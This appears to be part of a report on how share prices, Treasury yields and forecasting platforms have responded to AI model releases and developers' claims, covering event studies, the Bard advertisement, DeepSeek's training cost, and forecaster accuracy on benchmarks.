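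A claim about Anthropic's research did precede the last part of the rise. On 30 November the company published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers, reporting results that one of its unreleased models had discovered. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) lists other news that could explain the 7.1% gain on 3 December. Eight technology companies had called for faster adoption of new encryption standards the day before, and American agencies had said that recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Investors could also have been buying ahead of a decision due on 11 December about which companies would join the Nasdaq-100 index. An earlier jump in the shares coincided with a federal AI policy proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

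A formal event study could not yet separate these. By 3 December Anthropic's shares had traded on only 10 days, too few to estimate their normal returns. Their early volatility also makes effects hard to detect. If daily noise is 5%, a single announcement would have to move the price by about 14% for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Before the listing, people could bet on Anthropic's value but not own the shares. In early November, traders in *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a contract on the large betting site Polymarket, gave a 65.5% chance to a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion. The offer price put the company at the bottom of that range. By Moadel's account, the first day's close put it at $1.8 trillion, in a range traders had given an 18% chance. Whether the favourite won therefore depends on when the rules measure the valuation. Traders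 had bet only $319,365 across all eight outcomes, while Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars.

Contracts on a company's valuation measure what people expect investors to pay. Someone who thought Anthropic's claims were exaggerated, but expected other investors to believe them, should have bet on a high valuation. Private funding rounds are no better as a check. They happen months apart, and the company negotiates the price with a few large investors, so nobody can match a change in value to a particular release.

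### Averages over many releases

In *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, Terada (2025) measured abnormal returns for Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft around OpenAI's product launches, investments and partnerships. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had no significant effect on any of the five companies' returns, and Microsoft's investments in OpenAI had no significant effect on Microsoft's. The significant gains came when Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Edge browser, and when Apple built it into the iPhone's software.

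Terada concludes that OpenAI complements the large technology companies more than it competes with them. This is plausible, but the results support it less strongly than they appear to. Where no effect was found, the companies may simply be so large that the effect was too small to detect. Apple announced its partnership with OpenAI alongside a set of its own AI features, so the gain in its shares is little evidence of ChatGPT's effect. ChatGPT's release, the most consequential of the period, produced no visible reaction in the shares of the companies best placed to understand it, presumably because few investors yet knew what it was.

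Comparing groups of companies can reveal effects that are hard to see in single shares. Economists ranked American companies by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could help with. After its release, the highest-ranked companies gained about 5% relative to the lowest-ranked. Chou, Chen and He, in *OpenAI's technological announcements*, found that Taiwanese companies known as AI shares outperformed similar companies after OpenAI's announcements, and that the margin grew when they measured over longer periods. This could mean that investors absorbed the news slowly, or that AI shares were rising the whole time regardless of the announcements.

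The largest study of releases is *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, by Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026). They used records from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to more than 400 models, to measure weekly growth in AI use. For each American company, they estimated how strongly its share price had moved with this measure over the previous 13 weeks. They then tracked a long-short portfolio, which buys the fifth of companies most sensitive to AI use and bets against the least sensitive fifth, so its return is the difference between the two groups' returns.

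They compared 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which they call frontier providers, with 36 by other developers. The average gaps, with *t*-statistics in brackets, were:

| Trading days around the release | Adjustment for normal returns | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One before to one after | Market model | 1.09% (2.21) | 0.29% (0.86) |
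| One before to one after | Five factors and momentum | 0.61% (1.62) | 0.28% (1.19) |
| Release day to five after | Market model | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
| Release day to five after | Five factors and momentum | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

The frontier effect has a *t* above the usual threshold of about 2 under the market model, but below it after adjusting for company size, profitability, recent performance and similar factors. The figures also don't show that frontier releases matter more than others. Dividing each three-day average by its *t* gives standard errors of 0.49 and 0.33 points. If the two sets of releases are independent, the 0.80-point gap between the averages has a standard error of √(0.49² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.59 and a *t* of about 1.4.

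The portfolio also began to rise before frontier releases. Leaks and well-founded rumours could have caused this, but so could a general upward trend, since the portfolio gained an average of 0.6% a week over the sample. Some of the releases are also hardly separate events. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and Google launched Gemini 1.5 Flash the next day, so their three-day windows share two days.

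Borri and colleagues did not set out to assess the developers' claims. Investors who believed every announcement and investors who checked each one could produce the same average. The companies in the portfolio also have little to do with the claims. In the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, the one most sensitive to AI use was AppLovin, which sells advertising software, and the least sensitive was the vaccine maker Moderna.

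One of the 29 releases involved a known overstatement by a developer with listed shares. When Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday, 5 April 2025, it advertised a high rank on Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the model it let people download. Any reaction in Meta's share price can't be separated from the market turmoil around the release, because President Trump had just announced sweeping tariffs. The S&P 500 fell 6% on the Friday before the release and rose 9.5% on the Wednesday after. In a calmer market, the release could have been an ideal test of whether Meta's shares would fall.

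### Alphabet and the Bard advertisement

Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement on Twitter showed a Bard answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a European telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, shortly before Google presented its AI plans at an event in Paris. Alphabet's shares closed 7.7% lower that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value.

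The S&P 500 fell 1.1% that day. If Alphabet usually moves 1.1 times as much as the market, its abnormal return was about −6.5%, much more than ordinary noise. But Alphabet's shares had risen 4.6% on 7 February, when Microsoft presented a new Bing that used OpenAI's technology, so they lost only 3.4% over the two days. They fell another 4.4% on the 9th and didn't regain their level of the 7th until early April.

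The advertisement implied that Bard gave reliable answers, but the answer it showed was wrong. Astronomers had already pointed out the error on Twitter, and the advertisement had been public for two days when a news agency reported the mistake. The share price fell within hours of that report. Investors were reacting to a journalist's check of the claim, and the size of the fall reflected how much they cared about the result.

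It isn't clear that investors cared mainly about Google's error. The Paris event disappointed people who wanted to know when Google would add AI to its search engine, and Microsoft had just shown that its own AI search was ready. Microsoft's presentation contained mistakes too. Within a week, the independent researcher Dmitri Brereton showed that Bing had invented figures while summarising the clothing company Gap's accounts, but Microsoft's shares did not have a comparable fall. If investors had been pricing the accuracy of chatbots, both companies' shares should have fallen. They seem to have been pricing the threat to Google's search business, which they overestimated, at least for a while. Google's search revenue rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $175 billion in 2023.

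### Nvidia and DeepSeek's training cost

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model at the end of December 2024. Its technical report estimated the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model. Shares in Nvidia, whose chips nearly all developers use, fell 17% on Monday, 27 January.

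*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value and that public attention to DeepSeek's R1 peaked a week after the model's release. By then the cost claim had been public for a month, but DeepSeek's app had only reached the top of Apple's American download chart over the weekend.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes the fall in share prices as a delayed response to early adoption data and analyses. On this reading, investors sensibly waited for evidence from outside the company. Waiting made sense for judging the model's quality, since millions of people could try it, but not for judging its cost. Download figures don't show how many chips DeepSeek had used, so investors who doubted the company's cost figure on 24 January had no better reason to believe it on 27 January.

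The same paper compares R1 with Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in 2026 without any unusual claim about training efficiency. This time Nvidia's shares fell immediately, by 4.6%. The difference between the two falls fits the view that the cost claim accounted for much of the 2025 fall. But these are raw returns from only two events, and investors were used to strong Chinese models by the time Kimi K3 was released. Both falls were also unusual, since around a wider set of AI releases Nvidia's shares moved almost as they did on placebo dates.

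Other companies' share prices moved as if investors believed AI had become cheaper. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, measured returns from R1's release to 28 January, when American searches for DeepSeek peaked. Companies that had discussed generative AI in their earnings calls during the previous two years gained 1.2% relative to those that had not, or about $200 billion across 733 companies. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. The gains were larger among companies short of money, which benefit most from a free model, and among those with secrets to protect, which could run the model on their own computers.

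Zhao found no reversal of the customers' gains over the following month, but Nvidia's loss mostly reversed. Its shares rose 9% on 28 January and by 20 February had recovered about nine tenths of the fall. They dropped again during the tariff crisis, then passed their old level in June. A month of noisy prices can't prove that investors overreacted, but the pattern is consistent with it. They may have assumed that cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips, then realised that it could also lead people to use more AI.

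Later evidence about the claim is mixed. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek's arithmetic was wrong, and in September 2025 the company put the additional cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. But $5.576 million was the cost of one training run, and many people had repeated it as the cost of building the model. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. OpenAI also suggested that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models, though *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) noted that this was unconfirmed at the time. If it is true, OpenAI bore part of the real cost. The exaggeration came mostly from people who repeated the figure, and Nvidia's share price moved in the direction their version implied. In October 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

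### Software and security shares in 2026

Anthropic's announcements have moved the share prices of companies in very different industries. In early February 2026, it released a legal plugin for Claude that could review documents, flag risks, sort non-disclosure agreements and track compliance. Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information and software, each fell more than 10% in a day. Later that month, Anthropic announced a tool that searches code for security flaws, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Cloudflare fell about 8%. IBM fell 13% after Anthropic published a post about using Claude to modernise COBOL, an old programming language still used on many IBM machines.

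In *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) interpret the publishers' falls as a reassessment of competition. That is surely right, and it makes the falls weak evidence about the plugin. Anthropic had claimed that the plugin could help with certain tasks. To justify a fall of a tenth in the publishers' value, the plugin or its successors would also have to be reliable enough for lawyers to trust, and good enough without the publishers' databases that customers would cancel. Software shares had been falling before the announcement, so some of that day's selling may have had little to do with law.

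The legal publishers' shares partly recovered within the month. Thomson Reuters shares rose about 11% on 24 February, when Anthropic presented the company as a partner. No test of the plugin had come out since the shares fell. Investors had revised their view of who would profit from Claude, which didn't require them to change their view of what it could do. Subscription renewals by law firms will be a better test, but many of those contracts run for a year or more.

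AI models have become much better at finding security flaws, as claimed, but the inference that investors drew from this claim has held up less well. In February, they sold shares in security companies because they thought AI could do those companies' work. But on 3 December, after the agencies confirmed that companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks were up about 17% by midday, according to Associated Press figures that EconoTimes cites. Investors apparently bought the shares because AI had created more work for security companies. Both reactions are reasonable if the models are as capable as their developers say, so the direction of the price move doesn't show whether they are.

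### How lawsuits use a fall in the share price

Courts regularly treat a fall in a share price as evidence about a company's earlier statements. In an American securities class action, investors sue together for losses on shares they bought while the company was allegedly deceiving the market. These cases increasingly concern AI. Johannesson and colleagues cite a Stanford Law School database in which AI accounted for more than 40% of the 2025 filings classed as current trends.

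Investors who sue over a false claim estimate their damages from the fall in the share price when the truth came out. Suppose a company overstates what its software can do, and its shares fall from $100 to $88 when a newspaper reveals the exaggeration. An expert for the investors runs an event study and attributes $2 of the fall to a decline in the wider market. The other $10 is the estimated inflation, the amount by which the false claim had raised the price. Someone who bought at $100 and still held the shares when the news broke can claim $10 a share. Someone who bought and sold before the news has no claim, because the price was inflated by the same amount both times. If investors with claims hold 50 million shares, the damages are $500 million.

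Lawyers look at how the share price moves when a false claim is corrected, because a claim that only matches investors' expectations doesn't move the price when it is made. American courts accept that a false statement can cause harm by keeping a price up, and the later fall is then the only visible evidence of the inflation. In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), however, the Supreme Court warned that this reasoning weakens when the original statement was vague and the correction specific. Many AI claims are vague, so a fall after news of a failed test is weak evidence that calling a model "our most intelligent yet" had inflated the price.

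A shareholder suit against Apple shows how small the measurable effect can be. Investors sued in June 2025, alleging that Apple had misled them about how soon new features of its assistant Siri would be ready. Apple had presented the more capable Siri in June 2024, and on 7 March 2025 it said the features would take longer than expected. On the next trading day its shares fell 4.85% and the S&P 500 fell 2.7%. If Apple moves 1.2 times as much as the market, its abnormal return was only about −1.6%, which is within the normal range for a share with daily noise of 1.5%.

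Even a large and significant fall shows only that the news was bad. The investors still have to prove that the earlier statement was false or misleading, and that the company knew this or was reckless about it, usually with internal documents and testimony. Lawyers also tend to sue after large falls, so overstatements that did not hurt the share price rarely reach a court.

Anthropic's listing exposes it to such suits for the first time. Investors can also sue over false statements in the documents for a share sale, without having to prove intent. But the law caps those damages based on the offer price, which was $83. While the shares trade well above that, buyers have little to recover, even if a claim in the prospectus proves greatly exaggerated.

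### When competitors distort the estimate

An expert in a securities case usually compares the company's share price with an index of its industry as well as the whole market. The comparison assumes that the news about the company did not affect the index. Johannesson and colleagues, who work for a consultancy that provides such experts, use two cases from outside AI to show how this assumption can fail. When Intel disclosed delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020, its shares fell and those of its rival AMD rose. When American regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, Eli Lilly's shares rose too, because it was developing a similar drug.

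Suppose an AI developer admits that a model was much worse than advertised, and the admission lowers the developer's value by 10%. A competitor makes up 25% of the industry index, nothing else happens that day, and the developer's shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the index. If investors expect customers to switch, the competitor might gain 8%. The index then rises 2%, which implies a 2.4% gain for the developer, so its estimated abnormal return is −12.4%. If investors instead conclude that the technology is less capable than they thought, the competitor might fall 8%. The index then falls 2%, and the estimate is −7.6%. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, the two estimates differ by $72 billion.

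A large company can distort the broad market index. Nvidia made up about 6.5% of the S&P 500 in January 2025, so its 17% fall on the day of the DeepSeek panic accounted for about 1.1 points of the index's 1.5% decline. If Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the market, the usual calculation subtracts 3 points for the market's decline and leaves an abnormal return of −14%. Without Nvidia, the rest of the index fell only about 0.4%, which makes the abnormal return about −16%. The difference is about $75 billion of Nvidia's market value. Removing Nvidia doesn't fully correct the distortion, because other AI companies in the index fell for the same reason.

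Experts can leave the affected competitors out of the index, use only the broad market, or study prices minute by minute around the announcement. To leave out competitors, they have to judge which ones the news affected, and after a major AI release those could include chip makers, software companies and publishers. Minute-by-minute prices work best when the news has a precise time, as the Challenger explosion did. Researchers can find the minute Reuters published its story about Bard, but the news of what DeepSeek's model cost to train has no such precise time.

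## Bond yields and forecast revisions around AI model releases

Share prices mix investors' beliefs about AI with their beliefs about which companies will profit from it. Government bonds largely avoid this problem because the US Treasury owes its lenders the same amount whichever companies profit. Some economists have therefore looked in Treasury yields for signs that investors expect AI to transform the whole economy.

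### Why AI might raise interest rates

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argued that real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation, should rise if people expect either very fast growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so borrowers have to offer lenders a higher return. People who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save for later. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low at the time, so the paper concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly wrong.

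Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), illustrates the argument with a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how strongly people prefer the present to the future, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* is how willing people are to shift consumption between years. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, the paper's benchmark for transformative AI, implies a rate of 31%. Extinction risk raises *ρ*, so a 1% annual risk adds about one percentage point to the real rate.

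Uncertainty has the opposite effect because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. When growth is uncertain, the formula becomes

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ* − *Var*/(2*σ*²)

where *Var* is the variance of growth. Suppose people expect growth of 2% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The real rate is 1% + 2% − 0.02% = 2.98%. If news about AI raises expected growth to 3% but also raises the standard deviation to 20 points, the real rate falls to 1% + 3% − 2% = 2%. Lower rates can therefore accompany higher growth expectations.

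The link between growth and rates also breaks if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products keep an extra dollar as valuable as before. But Chow and colleagues found that real rates tend to be higher in countries and years where professional forecasters expect faster growth. They consider share prices a less reliable guide, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

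### Thirty release dates

Government borrowing and central banks also affect interest rates, so a low rate is weak evidence about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) therefore examines how yields changed around model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these developers because their models had most consistently ranked near the top of Arena.

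The study tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, then repeated the analysis with 15 days on each side. Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, so the windows overlap heavily. The 61-day windows add up to 1,830 trading days, but the whole period has only about 800.

A simple average would count many days more than once, so Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that divides each day's change in yield among the nearby releases. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on Tuesday, 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. That Friday was the third trading day after Claude's release and the first after GPT-5's. With the 15-day window, the regression treats the change in yield on that Friday as

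change = *a*₁ + *a*₃ + noise

where *a*₁ is the typical change one day after a release and *a*₃ is the typical change three days after. Adding up these daily effects across the window gives the total change around a typical release. The method assumes that every release has the same effects and that overlapping effects simply add up. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that this is an imperfect solution, but they think it better than ignoring the overlap.

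On a simple average, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. When a bond's yield falls, its price rises. A bond that pays $100 in 20 years costs $45.64 at a yield of 4% and $46.53 at 3.9%, so a fall of 10 basis points raises its price by about 2%. MIT Sloan's summary of an earlier version of the paper wrongly says that bond prices fell.

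Yields typically began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders get early access; the evaluation group METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) notes that the odds in a betting market on GPT-5's release week began to rise only four days before the launch. Information about the model's quality had been emerging gradually for months, so investors could have reacted to that. The early fall in yields is also consistent with a cause other than the release.

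### Tests against placebo dates

Inflation reports, bank failures and central bank decisions all moved yields during these three years. To test whether chance could explain the falls, Andrews and Farboodi ran the same regression on 5,000 sets of placebo dates. They picked these dates at random from all trading days, keeping the number in each calendar year the same as in the real data. The *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, comes from the share of random sets with a larger change. For 20-year Treasuries, it was below 0.01 with the 15-day window and 0.04 with the 30-day window.

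This permutation test assumes that release dates are as good as random within a year. That would be wrong if, for example, one developer's launch prompted rivals to hurry theirs. A second test, the time-shift test, keeps the release dates and their spacing but shifts the whole yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It assumes instead that daily changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release, so it leaves out the eight releases after 7 July 2025, including GPT-5. The *p*-values for 20-year Treasuries were 0.03 with the shorter window and 0.15 with the longer one.

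Andrews and Farboodi tested many maturities of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds, which raises the risk of a false positive. After correcting for this, they still found a significant fall in yields over the 15-day window with the permutation test (*p* = 0.039), but only a marginal one with the time-shift test (*p* = 0.080). They found no significant fall over the 30-day window with either test. The evidence that yields fall around releases in general is therefore moderate.

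### Sorting releases by what forecasters concluded

A release can show that AI is progressing faster or slower than people thought, and an average over all releases mixes the two. Andrews and Farboodi separated the two kinds of release with a Metaculus question that asks when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 days after it. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases, which they call "faster", and later around the other 13, which they call "slower".

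Yields fell significantly only around the 17 faster releases. The corrected *p*-values were:

| Releases | Permutation, 15-day window | Permutation, 30-day window | Time-shift, 15-day window | Time-shift, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A rank correlation tests the relationship more directly than these *p*-values, which alone don't prove that the two groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi ranked the 30 releases by the change in the Metaculus date and again by the change in yields. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. For 20-year Treasuries, the correlation was 0.59 over the 15-day window, so yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier by a larger amount. Over the 30-day window,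 the correlation was 0.17, which is not significant (*p* = 0.36).

The longer window includes more unrelated news, which could hide a real relationship. But the shorter window's result is probably less certain than its *p*-value suggests, because many of the windows overlap. For example, xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, so their 15-day windows share 29 of 30 daily changes in yields.

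Yields still fell around faster releases when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates. This matters because OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and the collapse alone could have moved yields. At long maturities, the fall also remained significant after they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew placebo dates from central bank meetings or inflation reports.

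The choice of release dates is another possible source of error. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), an early version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi dated xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024. The 2026 version uses 15 May, and the 15-day windows around the two dates do not overlap. Yields fell in both versions of the study, which is somewhat reassuring.

The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved as they did around placebo dates, whether releases were faster or slower. This is weak evidence that the releases didn't matter to shareholders. If the index has daily noise of 1%, it has noise of about 7.7% over 60 trading days. Even averaging 30 independent windows would leave noise of 1.4%, so a real effect of 2% could easily go undetected. Nvidia's shares are more volatile, so an even larger effect on them could be missed.

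### Open and closed models

Almost all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning that the developer does not release the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama. Björkegren compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones. From 15 trading days before a closed release to 15 days after it, yields on 30-year Treasuries fell 17.6 basis points relative to their trend. Around open releases they rose 12.8 basis points, although that rise is only marginally significant. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the effect was close to zero.

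This is hard to explain if yields respond to what models can do, because open and closed models use much the same technology. Open models tend to be weaker, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases with high and low Arena scores, or between those close to the best existing model and those further behind. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren also found no meaningful difference when sorting all 47 releases by the change in the Metaculus date. Both findings could hold if good news about closed models lowers yields and good news about open models raises them, but Björkegren's estimates for these smaller groups are too imprecise to confirm this.

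Investors may care who benefits from a model. A closed model's profits go mainly to its developer, while an open model might lead many companies to borrow and invest in their own AI systems, which would push rates up. Coincidence is also possible. OpenAI released the full version of o1, a closed model, on 5 December 2024, and Meta released Llama 3.3, an open one, the next day. Yields moved almost identically over the two windows, so this pair is not evidence that open and closed releases have opposite effects. Björkegren also checked the study's statistical methods on placebo dates and found that its 95% confidence intervals were slightly too narrow, with actual coverage of 91% to 92%.

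### Why good news might lower yields

Chow and colleagues argue that news of faster AI progress should raise yields, so the falls around model releases need explaining. Andrews and Farboodi suggested in the 2025 version of their paper that the releases might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, answered its title question with "No". In the 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi instead conclude that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. The falls in yields were similar in both versions, but economists had meanwhile proposed several ways good news about AI could lower yields.

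The simplest explanation for the fall in yields around releases is that investors lowered their growth expectations. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release lowered long-term real rates by about 0.098 percentage points relative to other dates. With *σ* = 0.5 in the Ramsey rule, expected annual consumption growth would have to fall by half as much, or 0.049 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points. Investors who expected 2% growth before ChatGPT would now expect about 0.5%, which is hard to believe.

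Investors could also have lowered their estimate of the annual probability of extinction or limitless wealth by 0.098 points per release, or 2.93 points in total. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both become worthless to investors if humanity died out or money stopped mattering, so a change in this probability should move both prices in the same proportion. But ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to inflation-linked ones at long maturities, so this can't be the whole explanation.

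In Andrews and Farboodi's simplified model, greater uncertainty about growth would lower expected interest rates more for distant years than for nearer ones. They found that expected rates fell by roughly the same amount across the years they examined, so greater uncertainty seems to have played little part in the fall.

Even if AI makes the economy richer, it may shift income from workers to shareholders. People who own few shares may then expect to become poorer and save more in safe bonds, which would lower yields. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero.

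**AI could increase demand for safe assets.** Wealthy households save a larger share of their income than other households, so if they receive most of the gains from AI, they will have more to invest and will put some of it into government bonds. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one doesn't require anyone to expect to consume less.

**Safer public finances.** Faster growth would increase tax revenue and make the US government less likely to default. The bond manager PIMCO thinks AI may lower rates partly by improving the outlook for public finances. But the cost of insuring against a US default mostly moved the same way around releases as around placebo dates, which is evidence against this explanation.

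These explanations don't account for why yields didn't rise around the 13 slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate the probability that human-level AI will exist by 2040. That probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases, but also by 0.5 points around the slower ones. Nearly all of these changes came in 2022 and 2023, because forecasters were almost certain of the answer after that.

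### What yields can say about a single claim

If the falls in yields are real and the releases caused them, investors learned something relevant to the whole economy from the releases. But they didn't necessarily check what the developers said, since a trader who discovers an exaggerated test score has no obvious way to profit from it in the bond market. Good news about AI might raise or lower yields, so the direction of a change doesn't show whether investors believed an announcement.

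Bond yields are also too noisy to judge a single release by. Suppose every release lowers yields by 10 basis points and other news moves them by 6 basis points on a typical day. Over 30 trading days the noise is 6 × √30 ≈ 33 basis points, so yields would still rise after about 38% of releases. An observer who took each rise as a sign of disbelief would be wrong every time.

Sorting releases by Metaculus revisions doesn't solve this problem, because a revision reflects what forecasters believed soon after the release. If a developer exaggerates and forecasters believe the claim, the forecast date moves earlier and the release counts as good news.

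Andrews and Farboodi do not publish labels for individual releases, so their paper doesn't show whether GPT-5 counted as faster or slower. They give only totals for 2025, when nine releases counted as faster and seven as slower. Even a published label would be weak evidence about OpenAI's claims, because Claude Opus 4.1 came out two trading days before GPT-5 and the two releases share 28 of the 30 daily changes in their 15-day windows. They would probably have received the same label even if one had impressed forecasters and the other had disappointed them.

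Andrews and Farboodi also analyzed a larger sample of 44 dates that includes the release of Llama 4, which Meta had advertised with an Arena rank earned by a different version of the model. If the other 43 releases each lowered yields by 10 basis points and Llama 4 had no effect because investors saw through the claim, the average fall would be 9.8 basis points instead of 10.

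## How well forecasting platforms judge claims about AI progress

A public forecast can match a developer's claim much more closely than a bond yield can, because the question can specify the test, the score and the date. People have answered such questions about AI for years, so we can now check how accurate they were. Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than overestimated them, while company leaders and other prominent predictors have more often expected too much.

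### How platforms combine estimates

Metaculus publishes a community prediction for each question, which is the median of its users' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. Manifold runs a play-money betting market, where anyone who thinks a price is wrong can trade to move it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute reports the median answer of each group. The website AI Digest runs a simpler, yearly survey. Its combined forecast is the median of the respondents' own medians, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

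Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and finds that taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts. But combining forecasts doesn't remove errors that forecasters share. Suppose a shared assumption makes 100 people's forecasts 10 points too low, and each forecast also has an independent error of 20 points. A typical individual misses by √(10² + 20²) ≈ 22 points, while the group's average misses by √(10² + 2²) ≈ 10 points, which adding a thousand more people would barely reduce.

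Forecasters stake little or nothing, so they need another reason to be careful. Metaculus scores them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, this rule favours people who report what they believe, but it penalises confident mistakes more severely. If an event happens, someone who gave it 1% scores −4.6 and someone who gave it 10% scores −2.3, whereas their Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.81, are fairly close. Forecasters compete mainly for leaderboard rank and reputation, and occasionally for prizes. *FutureEval spring results* reports on a tournament in which Metaculus offered $50,000 to the makers of forecasting programs.

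Manifold says on its market pages, including *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*, that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That average covers every subject on the site, so traders could be well calibrated on elections and sports but consistently slow to update their forecasts about AI.

### Benchmark scores since 2022

The 2022 tournament asked about three tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). It also asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

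| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters did much worse than experts here, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 settled questions. General forecasting skill evidently didn't transfer well to AI. Ordinary caution about technology doesn't seem to explain the errors, because both groups were too optimistic about clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

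AI Digest's survey tells a different story. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Question | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
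| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

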